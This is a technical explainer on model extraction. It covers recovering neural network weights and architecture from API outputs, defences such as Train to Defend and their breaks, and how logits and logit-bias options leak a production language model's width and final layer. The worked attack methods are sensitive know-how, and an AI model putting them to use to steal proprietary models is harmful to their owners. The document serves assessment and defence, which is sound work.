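# Extracting a model's parameters from its inference outputs, and what perturbing the outputs changes

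## What a model owner wants to keep secret, and what an answer reveals

Model extraction is the use of a machine-learning model's outputs to recover its parameters or to build another model that behaves like it. This is possible because many companies sell access to a model while keeping the model itself. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph, a row of figures about a loan applicant or a written question, and the company's server runs the model on it and returns an output. The file that holds the model never leaves the server, but every output is computed from the parameters in that file and so carries some information about them.

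A model owner wants to keep the model's architecture and parameters secret. A neural network's architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and the operation that each unit performs. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets. A unit in a simple network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and another parameter, the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. In a ReLU network, that function returns the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. The architecture and parameters together determine the output for every input.

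Vidal and Ferry (2026) state in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that information stays private only while the set of reconstructions compatible with what the attacker has seen remains large or uninformative. When this general condition is applied to model extraction, the reconstructions are candidate models, and each answer rules some out. The set shrinks at a rate that depends on what each answer contains, and the attacker can stop once it is small enough for their purpose.

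### Four goals of an attacker

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, rank attackers' aims by how closely the copy has to match the original. The most demanding aim is an exact copy, with the same architecture and weights. The next is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the original on every allowed input, even if its weights differ. The third is a high-fidelity surrogate, a model trained on the original's answers to agree with it, mistakes included, on a chosen kind of input. The least demanding aim is a model that is good at the same task.

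The last two are easy to confuse, but they differ whenever the original model is imperfect. Suppose the original classifies 90 of 100 handwritten digits correctly. A rival that classifies all 100 correctly is the better product, but its fidelity is only 90%, because a surrogate with perfect fidelity would also make the original's ten errors.

An owner who fears a cheaper competitor has to worry about the easiest goal, since customers will not care whether the competitor's product makes the same mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues contrast such theft with reconnaissance, in which the attacker studies a copy to prepare a different attack on the original. An attacker looking for images that the original misclassifies needs fidelity, because the original has to misclassify the same images as the copy. One who wants to examine the model's internal representations needs a functionally equivalent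 copy. An assurance that "the weights are safe" therefore does not rule out all of these attacks.

A fidelity figure also means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. Two models may agree on nearly all ordinary photographs and disagree on random noise. A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on any collection of inputs, but nobody can establish equivalence by sampling alone. Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing for it is NP-hard in general, even for someone who holds both sets of weights.

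### Weights that no query can tell apart

No attacker can reach the first goal for a ReLU network, because different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. For example, a unit might double its input *x*, subtract 4 and apply the ReLU function, and the next layer might multiply the result by 3, which contributes 3·ReLU(2*x* − 4) to the output. Doubling the numbers going into the unit and halving the number coming out gives 1.5·ReLU(4*x* − 8). Both expressions give 18 at *x* = 5 and zero at *x* = 1, and they agree everywhere else, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The units within a layer can also be reordered without changing the output, provided that each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights.

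Mathematicians call a change to the parameters that leaves the function the same a symmetry. A fully connected layer of *d* hidden units has one free positive scaling factor for each unit and *d*! possible orderings of the units, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the symmetries of other designs. In the attention mechanism of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, one can multiply a weight matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in a neighbouring matrix. This allows a much larger set of changes than rescaling single units does.

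These symmetries don't protect the owner, because a reordered and rescaled copy still gives the same output as the original on every input. An attacker can run it, sell it or inspect its internals, which match the original's except in order and scale. "Parameter recovery" in this field therefore means recovery up to these symmetries, and researchers must align the order and scale of the two models before measuring the error in the recovered weights.

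Two networks can give the same outputs even when their weights differ by more than reordering and rescaling. Zhao and colleagues report that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, except in a degenerate case where two units switch on and off along the same surface. They also report that deeper ReLU networks can have other, hidden symmetries. For example, if a unit never switches on, many of its weights can change without affecting the output. The conclusion for the owner stays the same, because customers have no reason to prefer the original if the difference never shows in any output.

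### From full scores to sampled text

A model might have to choose among four answers, A to D, such as four diagnoses or four candidates for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each answer. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all four. A service can return more or less of this information, as the table shows for a single input.

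| Interface | What comes back | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | 2, 1, −1, −2 | None of the final scores |
| Rounded scores | 0.70, 0.26, 0.03, 0.01 | Further decimals; the common level of the logits |
| Top two log-probabilities | A: −0.362, B: −1.362 | How C and D share the remaining 4.7%; the common level of the logits |
| Label only | A | How close B came |
| Sampled text | One answer drawn at random; A about 70 times in 100 | Which answer the model ranks first, until someone repeats the query |

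The common level disappears in the second row because adding the same number to all four logits leaves every probability unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues rank five similar levels of access, from logits down to the label alone. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ordering, with raw output leaking most and the label least.

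The order is a rule of thumb. Two log-probabilities given to ten decimal places may determine a model more precisely than a full list given to two decimal places. Sampled text reveals the least per answer, but if the service draws a new sample each time, repeating one query 10,000 times gives A's probability to within about half a percentage point. A label-only interface would return only A every time.

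Request options can also move an interface up the ranking, so an assessor should rank it with every option switched on. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reports that no production model that its authors knew of returned full logits. Services returned the top few log-probabilities instead; OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) documents a limit of five per position at that time. Some services also let users set a logit bias, a number added to the logit of a chosen token. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes how to exploit this even where the service returns only the top token. In the example, a bias of 0.9 on B leaves A on top, and a bias of 1.1 puts B there. The user can repeatedly halve the interval between these values to find the threshold, 1, which is the gap between the two logits.

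### Five queries for five numbers

The simplest model shows how answers turn into parameters. Let a service compute a score from four input numbers by multiplying each by a weight and adding a bias:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *b*

The owner's secret is *w* = (2, −1, 0.5, 3) and *b* = 4. The attacker knows the form of the equation, chooses the inputs and sees exact scores. The input (0, 0, 0, 0) returns 4, which is the bias because every product is zero. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) returns 6, so the first weight is 6 − 4 = 2. The input (0, 1, 0, 0) returns 3, so the second weight is −1. The inputs (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) return 4.5 and 7, so the third and fourth weights are 0.5 and 3. The attacker can now compute the score for any input without another query, such as 8.5 for (1, 1, 1, 1).

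The inputs above make the arithmetic easy, but any five inputs work as long as none of the resulting linear equations follows from the others. The five equations then have a single solution for the five unknowns. Four queries are too few, because without the last one above, *w*₄ could be any number. A model with *d* weights and a bias needs *d* + 1 queries, regardless of how many records the owner used to train it. This model has no hidden units to reorder or rescale, so the attacker recovers the exact numbers in the owner's file.

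Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, converts the score *s* into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). The attacker can recover the score with *s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For example, a returned probability of 0.98201 gives a score of 4.

If the service returns only "yes" for scores of zero or more and "no" otherwise, doubling all five parameters changes no label. Labels can therefore determine the parameters only up to a common scale, and the attacker has to search for the boundary between yes and no. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) compares this approximate search with the use of counterfactual explanations, which some services provide for transparency. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would have flipped the decision. If change is measured by straight-line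 distance, a single exact counterfactual reveals the entire boundary, so an explanation can reveal more than the score that the owner withheld. The shortest path to a flat boundary runs at right angles to it, so the path's direction gives the proportions of the weights, and its end point, which lies on the boundary, then fixes the bias. If the service instead adds up the absolute changes in each input, the paper's bound rises to five queries for four inputs.

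### The first attacks on prediction services

Chen and colleagues trace the problem of recovering a network's parameters to a 1991 paper by Baum. In 2005, Lowd and Meek showed how to approximate a linear classifier from the labels it outputs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) made the subject a commercial concern by examining services where customers trained models and, in some cases, charged others for predictions. The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, and informed the affected companies in February 2016.

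Amazon's service used logistic regression and returned precise probabilities, so the method was essentially the one above. For a model that recognised handwritten digits, 650 queries were enough, one per unknown parameter. They took 70 seconds and cost seven cents, and the copy matched the original on every input tested. BigML sold access to decision trees, which lead an input through a series of questions to an end point with a label and a confidence value. A decision tree has no equation to solve, but the confidence value served to identify the end point. Tramèr and colleagues varied one input feature at a time and watched for changes in that value, which let them map a tree with 26 end points in 1,150 queries and under eleven minutes.

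They also measured what withholding the scores would achieve. Across a set of two-class logistic models, extraction took 41 queries on average with probabilities and about 2,050 with labels alone. That is a fiftyfold increase, but at the minimum price Google then set, 50 cents per thousand queries, it moves the bill from about two cents to about a dollar. An attacker content with more than 99% agreement needed only 827 label queries on average. (Rounding the scores, which the same researchers tried, is a milder version of the same defence.)

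For neural networks, the equations were no longer linear, and the solver could settle on parameters that nearly fitted the answers but were not the original's. For a network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on over 99.9% of inputs. The copy was a very high-fidelity surrogate, but the result left open whether anyone could recover the weights themselves.

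### What an assessor has to establish

The five-query example relied on conditions that a real service may or may not meet. How much an attacker can learn depends first on who chooses the inputs. An attacker who can send any input can choose the most revealing queries, while one who only observes answers to other people's requests cannot. Even so, Otto and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, an arbitrary set of labelled points determines the labels of a whole region around and beyond them. Processing between the customer and the model also matters. Amazon's service by default sorted numerical inputs into bins before passing them to the model, so Tramèr and colleagues first had to locate the bin edges by looking for jumps in the output.

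Restricting the range of inputs hinders an attacker much more when the outputs are inexact. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker may submit any list of real numbers and that the model computes in 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about sixteen significant digits. A photograph allows only 256 levels per colour value, and a chatbot accepts only text. An attacker with exact outputs can still solve the equations using a narrow range of inputs, but a narrow range magnifies any errors in the outputs. For example, if two inputs can differ by at most 0.01 and each score is off by up to 0.005, the error in the computed weight can reach 1.

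Nearly all published methods for recovering weights assume the attacker knows the architecture, so keeping it secret used to look like a strong defence. But many owners start from a publicly released model, whose architecture is already known. For fully connected ReLU networks that return their raw output, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered the number and width of the layers together with the weights, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. They guess a width, run part of the attack, and check for signs that appear only when the guess is wrong or only when it is right. Owners of such networks therefore can't rely on a secret architecture to do more than delay an attack.

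The query budget is the number of queries an attacker can make or a provider permits. Whether a given budget is safe depends on the network and on how exact a copy the attacker needs. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks only 3*k* units wide that take on the order of *p*^*k* queries to copy exactly, where *p* is the number of values each input can take. For 8-bit images and *k* = 4, that is more than four billion queries. These networks return zero except on a tiny fraction of inputs, which the attacker has to find by chance. But a copy that misses this fraction still agrees with the original almost everywhere, so the bound does not protect an owner against surrogates.

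### What private inference promises

The customer may also have something to keep secret, such as a hospital that wants a diagnosis from a company's model without disclosing the scan. Private inference uses cryptographic protocols to let a client obtain the model's answer without showing the server the input or receiving the weights. For instance, the client can encrypt the input in a way that lets the server compute on it without being able to read it. These protocols are designed to ensure that the client learns nothing about the model beyond what the answer itself reveals. Even with a flawless protocol, a client who made five queries for the linear score above would receive five exact scores and could solve for the five parameters as before. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) accordingly lists encrypted inference among the protections for data and does not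 include it among the defences against model extraction.

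## Judging whether exact weights can be recovered from numerical outputs

The five-query attack works because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. The slope of a ReLU network changes only where a unit switches on or off. In between, the network behaves like a linear model, and an attacker who receives exact scores can measure its slope with a few queries. Researchers use the term "critical point" for an input at which one unit switches. Comparing the slopes on either side of a critical point isolates that unit from the others, and most methods for recovering exact weights rely on this comparison.

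### Two kinks in a one-input network

A network with one input, two hidden units and one output is enough to show the method:

*f*(*x*) = 2·ReLU(*x* − 1) − ReLU(*x* + 0.5)

The attacker sees only the value of *f*. Inputs of −2 and −1 both return 0, so the slope on the left is 0. Inputs of 0 and 0.1 return −0.5 and −0.6, which gives a slope of −1. Inputs of 2 and 2.1 return −0.5 and −0.4, which gives a slope of 1. Neighbouring lines, when extended, meet at two kinks, *x* = −0.5 and *x* = 1. The attacker can check these by querying both points. The outputs, 0 and −1.5, lie on the extended lines, as they should if there are no other kinks in between.

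A hidden unit with incoming weight *w*, bias *b* and outgoing weight *c* contributes *c*·ReLU(*wx* + *b*) to the output. This term bends at *x* = −*b*/*w*, where its slope changes by *c*|*w*|. At *x* = 1 the slope of the output rises by 2, so the unit that bends there has *b* = −*w* and *c*|*w*| = 2. At *x* = −0.5 the slope falls by 1, so the unit that bends there has *b* = *w*/2 and *c*|*w*| = −1.

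The kinks do not show how the 2 is split between the incoming and outgoing weights, but this doesn't hinder the attacker, because the scaling symmetry leaves the function unchanged. They also do not show on which side of the kink the unit is active, which does matter. The unit at 1 could be 2·ReLU(*x* − 1), active to the right, or 2·ReLU(1 − *x*), active to the left. Both bend by the same amount in the same place, but they differ by 2*x* − 2, and rescaling cannot remove that difference.

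In this small network, the slope on the far left shows whether each unit switches on or off as *x* rises. The slope is 0 if both units switch on, −2 if only the unit at 1 is reversed, 1 if only the unit at −0.5 is reversed, and −1 if both are reversed. The attacker measured 0, so both units switch on as *x* rises. In a deeper network, the attacker does not know what slope to expect, because layers with unknown weights lie between the unit and the output.

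### From one unit to a whole network

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended this reasoning to networks with many inputs and several layers. The attacker picks a random line through the input space and queries points along it, which reduces the search to the one-input case. When the slope differs between two points, the attacker repeatedly narrows the interval between them to locate a critical point.

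At that point *x*, the attacker takes a small step ε in some direction Δ, takes the same step backwards, and computes

[*f*(*x* + εΔ) + *f*(*x* − εΔ) − 2*f*(*x*)] / ε

The forward and backward changes cancel for every unit that does not switch, leaving *c*|*w*·Δ|. Here *w* is now the list of the switching unit's incoming weights, and *c* is a constant that depends on the later layers. In the one-input example, a step of 0.1 at *x* = 1 gives (−1.4 − 1.4 + 3)/0.1 = 2, the change of slope found before.

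Suppose a unit has incoming weights of 3 and −2, and *c* is 1. The formula returns only absolute values, so a step along the first input gives 3 and a step along the second gives 2. To find whether the signs match, the attacker also steps along both inputs at once. This gives 1, whereas weights of the same sign would give 5, so the second weight must be −2/3 of the first. Repeating this for every input gives all the ratios, which Carlini and colleagues call the unit's signature. The attacker can then calculate the bias from the critical point, where the weighted sum and the bias add up to zero.

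The attacker then has to determine the sign of each unit, meaning the side of its boundary on which the unit is active. Once they have the signatures and signs, they can compute the layer's output for any input, treat that output as the input to the next layer, and repeat the process. The final layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can find its weights by solving a set of linear equations, reusing answers to earlier queries.

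From the second layer onwards, some weights can't be recovered at any given critical point, because a unit that is off in the previous layer outputs zero and the weight attached to it has no effect on the output. For example, one critical point might yield the partial signature (2, 4, ?, 6) and another (1, 2, 5, ?). The first two entries have the same ratio in both, so the attacker concludes that both points belong to one unit and combines them into (1, 2, 5, 3). Real signatures have many more entries, which makes an accidental match less likely.

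### The first results and the sign problem

The largest network that Carlini and colleagues attacked had about 100,000 parameters, with 784 pixel values as input and one hidden layer of 128 units. Recovery took about three million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output was within 0.00000003 of the original's on every allowed input. The deeper networks they attacked were far smaller. One with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units had 4,020 parameters and took about 370,000 queries. In all cases, the attacker knew the architecture, could submit any real numbers, and received a single unprocessed score computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

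The signs in the largest network's wide layer were easy to recover because the attacker controlled 784 inputs and the layer had only 128 units. The attacker could therefore change one unit's weighted sum while keeping the others fixed. If the output doesn't change, the unit is off. Deeper layers seldom allow such control, so Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs in the layer. Ten units require 1,024 combinations, and 256 units would require more than 10^77.

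Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with a test called the neuron wiggle. At a critical point, the attacker changes the input slightly in a direction that moves the chosen unit's weighted sum a lot and the other units' sums as little as possible, then makes the opposite change. The ReLU passes on the change only on the side where the unit is active, so the larger response in the output identifies that side. The other units can mask the effect at any one point, so the researchers repeated the test at 200 points and weighed the results together. The test takes time polynomial in the number of units, whereas the earlier search's time doubled with each additional unit.

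They tried the method on a network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights, and finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the demonstration covered only the signs and took the signatures as given, so it did not extract the whole model.

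Foerster and colleagues ran both stages together and found that recovering the signatures was the bottleneck. In larger models, finding the signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time. The complete extraction they highlight took 98 minutes, for a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, about one-seventieth the size of the CIFAR-10 network. They also found that repeating the wiggle often does not correct a wrong sign. Units that closely resemble others in their layer are hard to move alone, and for many networks the number of correct signs stopped rising after about 25 repetitions.

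### Why depth stopped the attack

Until 2025, attempts at full recovery stalled at about the third hidden layer. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traced this to two errors in how the original attack recovers signatures, both of which become more common with depth.

One obstacle is a shortage of independent equations. If five units are on in layer 3 at a critical point but only three are on in layer 2, every change the attacker makes at the input has to pass through those three. The five can therefore move in at most three independent ways, which gives at most three independent equations for five weights. In one eight-layer test network, only about 6% of the critical points in layer 4 gave equations with a single solution. To get around this, Liu and colleagues combine pairs of critical points. Each point leaves a set of possible answers, and if both points belong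 to the same unit, the true weights lie where the two sets intersect. This made at least 90% of the critical points in the target layer usable.

The other error is assigning a unit to the wrong layer, which can happen because a critical point found on a random line could come from any layer. Carlini and colleagues had assumed that partial signatures from deeper layers would almost never match one another, so any group of more than two matching signatures had to come from the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues show that deeper units can produce matching signatures too. To filter these out, they use the shape of the surface formed by a unit's critical points, which bends only where a unit in an earlier layer switches. The attacker has already recovered the earlier layers, so they can predict those bends. If the real surface departs from the prediction, the unit lies deeper and the attacker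 discards the point. Some deeper units pass this test, so Liu and colleagues apply a second filter to whole groups of signatures.

With these corrections, Liu and colleagues recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The relative error was at most 3.6 × 10^−4 on 73% of the input space. Duan and Tang (2026), in *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, describe this as the first successful extraction of eight-layer networks. It is an advance in depth, but the layers are very narrow. Of the CIFAR-10 network's 25,097 parameters, 24,584 belong to the first hidden layer, which earlier attacks could recover, and the other 513 belong to the later layers.

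### Unknown architectures and convolutional networks

Shen and colleagues do not need to know the architecture in advance because a wrong guess at a layer's width can be detected in the next step of the attack. If a layer has eight units and the attacker assumes ten, the signatures recovered for the following layer end in two zeros, because those two positions correspond to no real unit. If the guess is too low, a test in the sign step fails. The test compares the output at a chosen input with the outputs at two nearby inputs, exactly one of which should match it when the width is right. The attack stops at the layer whose units always affect the output with the same strength. This must be the last hidden layer, since only that layer feeds the output directly. The attacker still has to know how many numbers go in and come out, which any customer of the service can see.

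Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. Many then use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window and so hides many of the points where ReLU units switch. Max pooling also creates a new kind of kink where two values tie for the largest. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use these ties to recover a kernel. The change in slope at a tie gives the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel, and the attacker can solve for the kernel from that difference. The researchers tested the attack on networks including variants of LeNet-5, an early design for reading digits. *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026) uses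 similar ties to recover weights from a compact version of VGG, a later and deeper design, trained on CIFAR-10. Both attacks require knowing the architecture in advance.

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) then showed that the recovered signatures reveal the architecture. A convolutional unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its signature is zero everywhere else. The patch size gives the kernel size, and the smallest distance between patches shows how far the kernel moves at each step. For a network with two convolutional layers, the whole recovery took 2^20.48 queries (about 1.5 million) and under three minutes. Working out the architecture needed about 214,000 of those queries and no extra ones, and keeping it secret would have delayed this attacker by about 17 seconds.

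Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended Carlini and colleagues' attack on ReLU networks to smooth activation functions by measuring higher-order derivatives. Carlini and colleagues had thought that smooth functions would defeat the attack because they have no kinks. For several smooth functions, the signatures were easier to recover than with ReLU. The extended attack could also identify a secret activation function. It needs high numerical precision and may recover only some of the parameters, but an owner can no longer treat a smooth activation as a defence.

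The table compares what the main demonstrations recovered. In every row the researchers could submit any inputs they liked and saw numerical outputs.

| Demonstration | Network | What they recovered | Reported cost or error | Told in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | One hidden layer of 128 units; 100,480 parameters | All parameters | 2^21.5 queries; error at most 2^−25 | Architecture |
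| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Eight hidden layers of 256 units; 1.2 million weights | Signs only | 32 minutes on 256 cores | Architecture and all signatures |
| Foerster and colleagues | Two hidden layers; 16,721 parameters | All parameters | 98 minutes | Architecture |
| Liu and colleagues, on deep networks | Eight hidden layers of 8 units; about 25,000 parameters | Almost all weights | Relative error at most 3.6 × 10^−4 on 73% of inputs | Architecture |
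| Liu and colleagues, on convolutional networks | Two convolutional layers and a small fully connected part | Architecture and parameters | 2^20.48 queries; under three minutes | Nothing about the convolutional layers |

### How much precision the attack needs

As with the linear model, a small step magnifies any error in the outputs, here because the slope formula divides by ε. In 64-bit arithmetic, rounding shifts an output between 1 and 2 by at most about 10^−16. The formula combines four such errors, so with a step of 10^−6 the change of slope is off by at most about 4 × 10^−10. Many current models compute in 16-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers in the same range are about 0.001 apart, and the same step could give an error of 2,000. The attacker can reduce the error to 0.01 with a step of 0.2, but that step may cross several critical points and mix the effects of their units.

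Errors also pass from one layer to the next, because the attacker uses the layers already recovered to set up the equations for the next one. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on this effect for a related method that works from labels. If *e* is the combined error from the measurements and the earlier layers, the sine of the angle between the recovered and the true weight direction is at most 2*e*/δ, where δ is small when the measurements nearly repeat one another. With *e* = 0.001, the bound is 0.004 for δ = 0.5 but 0.2 for δ = 0.01, which is a large error to carry into the next layer.

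An attacker can reduce such errors when a service returns several scores at once, because the slopes of all the scores change together when one unit switches. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, write these changes as a matrix, Δ = *cr*ᵀ, in which every row is a multiple of the same list *r*, the unit's signature. A ten-class classifier therefore supplies up to ten noisy copies of each signature at once. Combining them improved the estimates in tests with 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, most clearly with 32 bits. The improvement was in estimates of individual signatures, and Abad and colleagues do not present it as a stronger attack on whole networks.

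Papers differ on how much protection low precision gives. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) consider the polynomial-time attacks inapplicable to the models they study, which are larger convolutional networks with expanding layers in 16-bit arithmetic. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) reports recovering the parameters of small synthetic transformer blocks that ran in 16-bit formats. Those blocks are far simpler than a deployed model, but the result shows that 16-bit arithmetic alone does not rule out recovery.

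### Train to Defend and its break

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed the first defence designed specifically against these attacks. It changes how the owner trains the model and adds no work when the model answers queries. Training normally minimises a loss that measures the model's mistakes. Kurian and Aysu add a penalty for differences between units in the same layer:

loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖²

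The sum runs over chosen pairs of units, and λ sets how strongly training pulls their weights together. The owner can apply the penalty to the first layer alone, since the attacks have to remove that layer before they can reach the others.

Similar units are meant to switch together, so that the attacker can't measure one without the other. Take two units without biases, with incoming weights (1, 2) and (1, 2.2) and outgoing weights of 1. If a step crosses both of their kinks, the attacker measures the sum, (2, 4.2), which gives a ratio of 2.1 that is wrong for both units. In Kurian and Aysu's tests, existing attacks extracted unprotected networks in 14 minutes to four hours but failed on the protected ones for as long as the tests ran. Protection changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

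The argument is weaker than these results suggest. Kurian and Aysu explain it with two identical units, but mixing identical units doesn't hurt the attacker. If both units had the weights (1, 2), the sum would be (2, 4), and its ratio of 2 would be correct. The attacker would recover one unit instead of two, but merging identical units leaves the function unchanged, as Canales-Martínez and colleagues note. The exception is a pair whose outgoing weights cancel, which contributes nothing to the function. So the protection has to come from units that are similar but not identical, and these switch at different inputs. When the second input is 1, the two units in the earlier example switch at first inputs of −2 and −2.2, so a step of 0.001 crosses only one of these points.

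*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general version of this argument and identifies the sorting of signatures as the real obstacle. The original attack assigns two signatures to the same unit if enough of their ratios agree. Similar units agree on many ratios, so the attack groups their signatures together by mistake, even though the measurements are still good. The paper's replacement, SimBreak, looks for a single scaling factor that fits all the weights the two signatures have in common, then checks that it also fits the biases.

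They tested SimBreak on six protected MNIST networks, with first layers of up to 64 units. Changing only the sorting rule raised the share of first-layer signatures recovered from 0% to 100%, with a relative error of at most 2^−22.27, or about two in ten million. This removes the barrier the defence was meant to create. Similar units might still make the signs harder to find. When Foerster and colleagues moved a unit closer to its neighbours, the wiggle gave the wrong sign with high confidence. But if the first layer is narrower than its input, the attacker can usually find the signs from linear equations without the wiggle. Near-identical units do make those equations more sensitive to error, but nobody designed or tested that remaining difficulty as a defence, so an owner can't count on it.

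Kurian and Aysu ran published attacks against their defence for up to two days, but the attacks tested the same sorting rule throughout, so running them longer would have added little. For other claims of protection too, the informative test is one in which the attacker knows about the defence and adapts the attack to it.

### What to check in a real model

Withholding raw scores does not rule out weight recovery. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that an attacker can use probabilities instead, because the kinks remain after the softmax function. Returning fewer digits or no scores makes recovery harder but not impossible. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found that rounding stopped the original attack but that an adapted attack still recovered models. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction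 Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes recovery from labels alone for networks 16 units wide.

The input format limits how small a change the attacker can make to an input. A risk-scoring service that accepts decimal numbers may let a client change one of them by a millionth. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels, so the smallest change is about 0.004 of the brightness range, and resizing or compression can disturb even that. An internal interface that passes numbers straight to the network may be more exposed than the public one. The assessor should also find out which number format the model uses for its computations.

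The next factor is the network's size and structure. The demonstrations with complete results used plain stacks of fully connected or convolutional layers. The largest had about 100,000 parameters, nearly all in one hidden layer, and the deeper networks had far fewer. A small scoring model with a few dozen units per layer falls within or near this range, while a large image model with hundreds of units in each of many layers falls well outside it. Layers that are wider than the ones before them also make extraction harder, because the attacker has fewer independent ways to move their units. The assessor should still leave a margin, since a single paper raised the depth that attackers could reach from three hidden layers to eight.

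A program can readily send as many queries as the published attacks require. At Google's 2016 price of 50 cents per thousand queries, the three million queries of the 2020 attack would have cost about $1,500. A client sending ten queries per second would need about three and a half days. If the service allows that much traffic from one customer, or from several accounts that one person could hold, the number of queries required does not prevent the attack on a small network.

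An owner can also run the attack in-house, since Carlini and colleagues and Liu and colleagues have published their code. The owner has the true weights and can therefore check each stage separately, which an outsider can't do. The test should use the real interface, with all its rounding and input processing, and should keep the true weights out of the attack itself, because they can help it succeed. Biswas and colleagues describe their extraction as "assisted" because their program had access to the original's gradients, internal values and weights. When they withheld the true weights from the search for signs, it found fewer of the correct signs, yet the finished copies still agreed closely with the originals' predictions. On their two smallest networks, agreement on fresh inputs ranged from 98.9% to 99.9%. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that an attacker has the weights, so the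 owner has to compare the weights themselves, after matching the order and scale of the units.

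## Judging how exposed a language model is

The attacks on ReLU networks do not work on a language model that accepts only text, because they depend on changing an input by tiny amounts and a customer can only choose tokens from a fixed list. Production models also contain attention and normalisation steps that those attacks can't handle, and they are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted before. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* avoided these obstacles by starting at the last layer instead of the first. The last layer is linear, and in 2023 a few commercial interfaces returned enough information about its output for an outsider to recover the layer.

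### Why logits reveal a model's width

To predict the next token, a transformer condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the hidden dimension, *h*, or the model's width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by the projection matrix, *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one logit per token. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. The smallest LLaMA model, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096.

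A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2 illustrates the consequences. The table gives its projection matrix and its logits for three prompts, whose hidden states are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1).

| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

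An attacker sees only the last three columns. For every token, the logit for prompt 3 is the logit for prompt 2 minus the logit for prompt 1. Any further prompt will also give a combination of the columns for prompts 1 and 2, because the hidden state has only two numbers. The attacker collects columns until each new one is a combination of those already collected. The number of independent columns is the hidden dimension. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reports the same leak. It describes a model's outputs as confined to a flat subspace, which in the toy model is a plane inside a four-dimensional space.

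Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Attackers therefore use singular values, which measure how far a table of numbers extends in each of several perpendicular directions. The toy table has singular values of 8.95, 3.99 and 0, so the model uses two directions. If the service returned 1.1 instead of 1 for token C in prompt 3, the third value would rise to about 0.03, still less than a hundredth of the second. The attacker looks for the largest proportional drop from one value to the next and counts the values before it.

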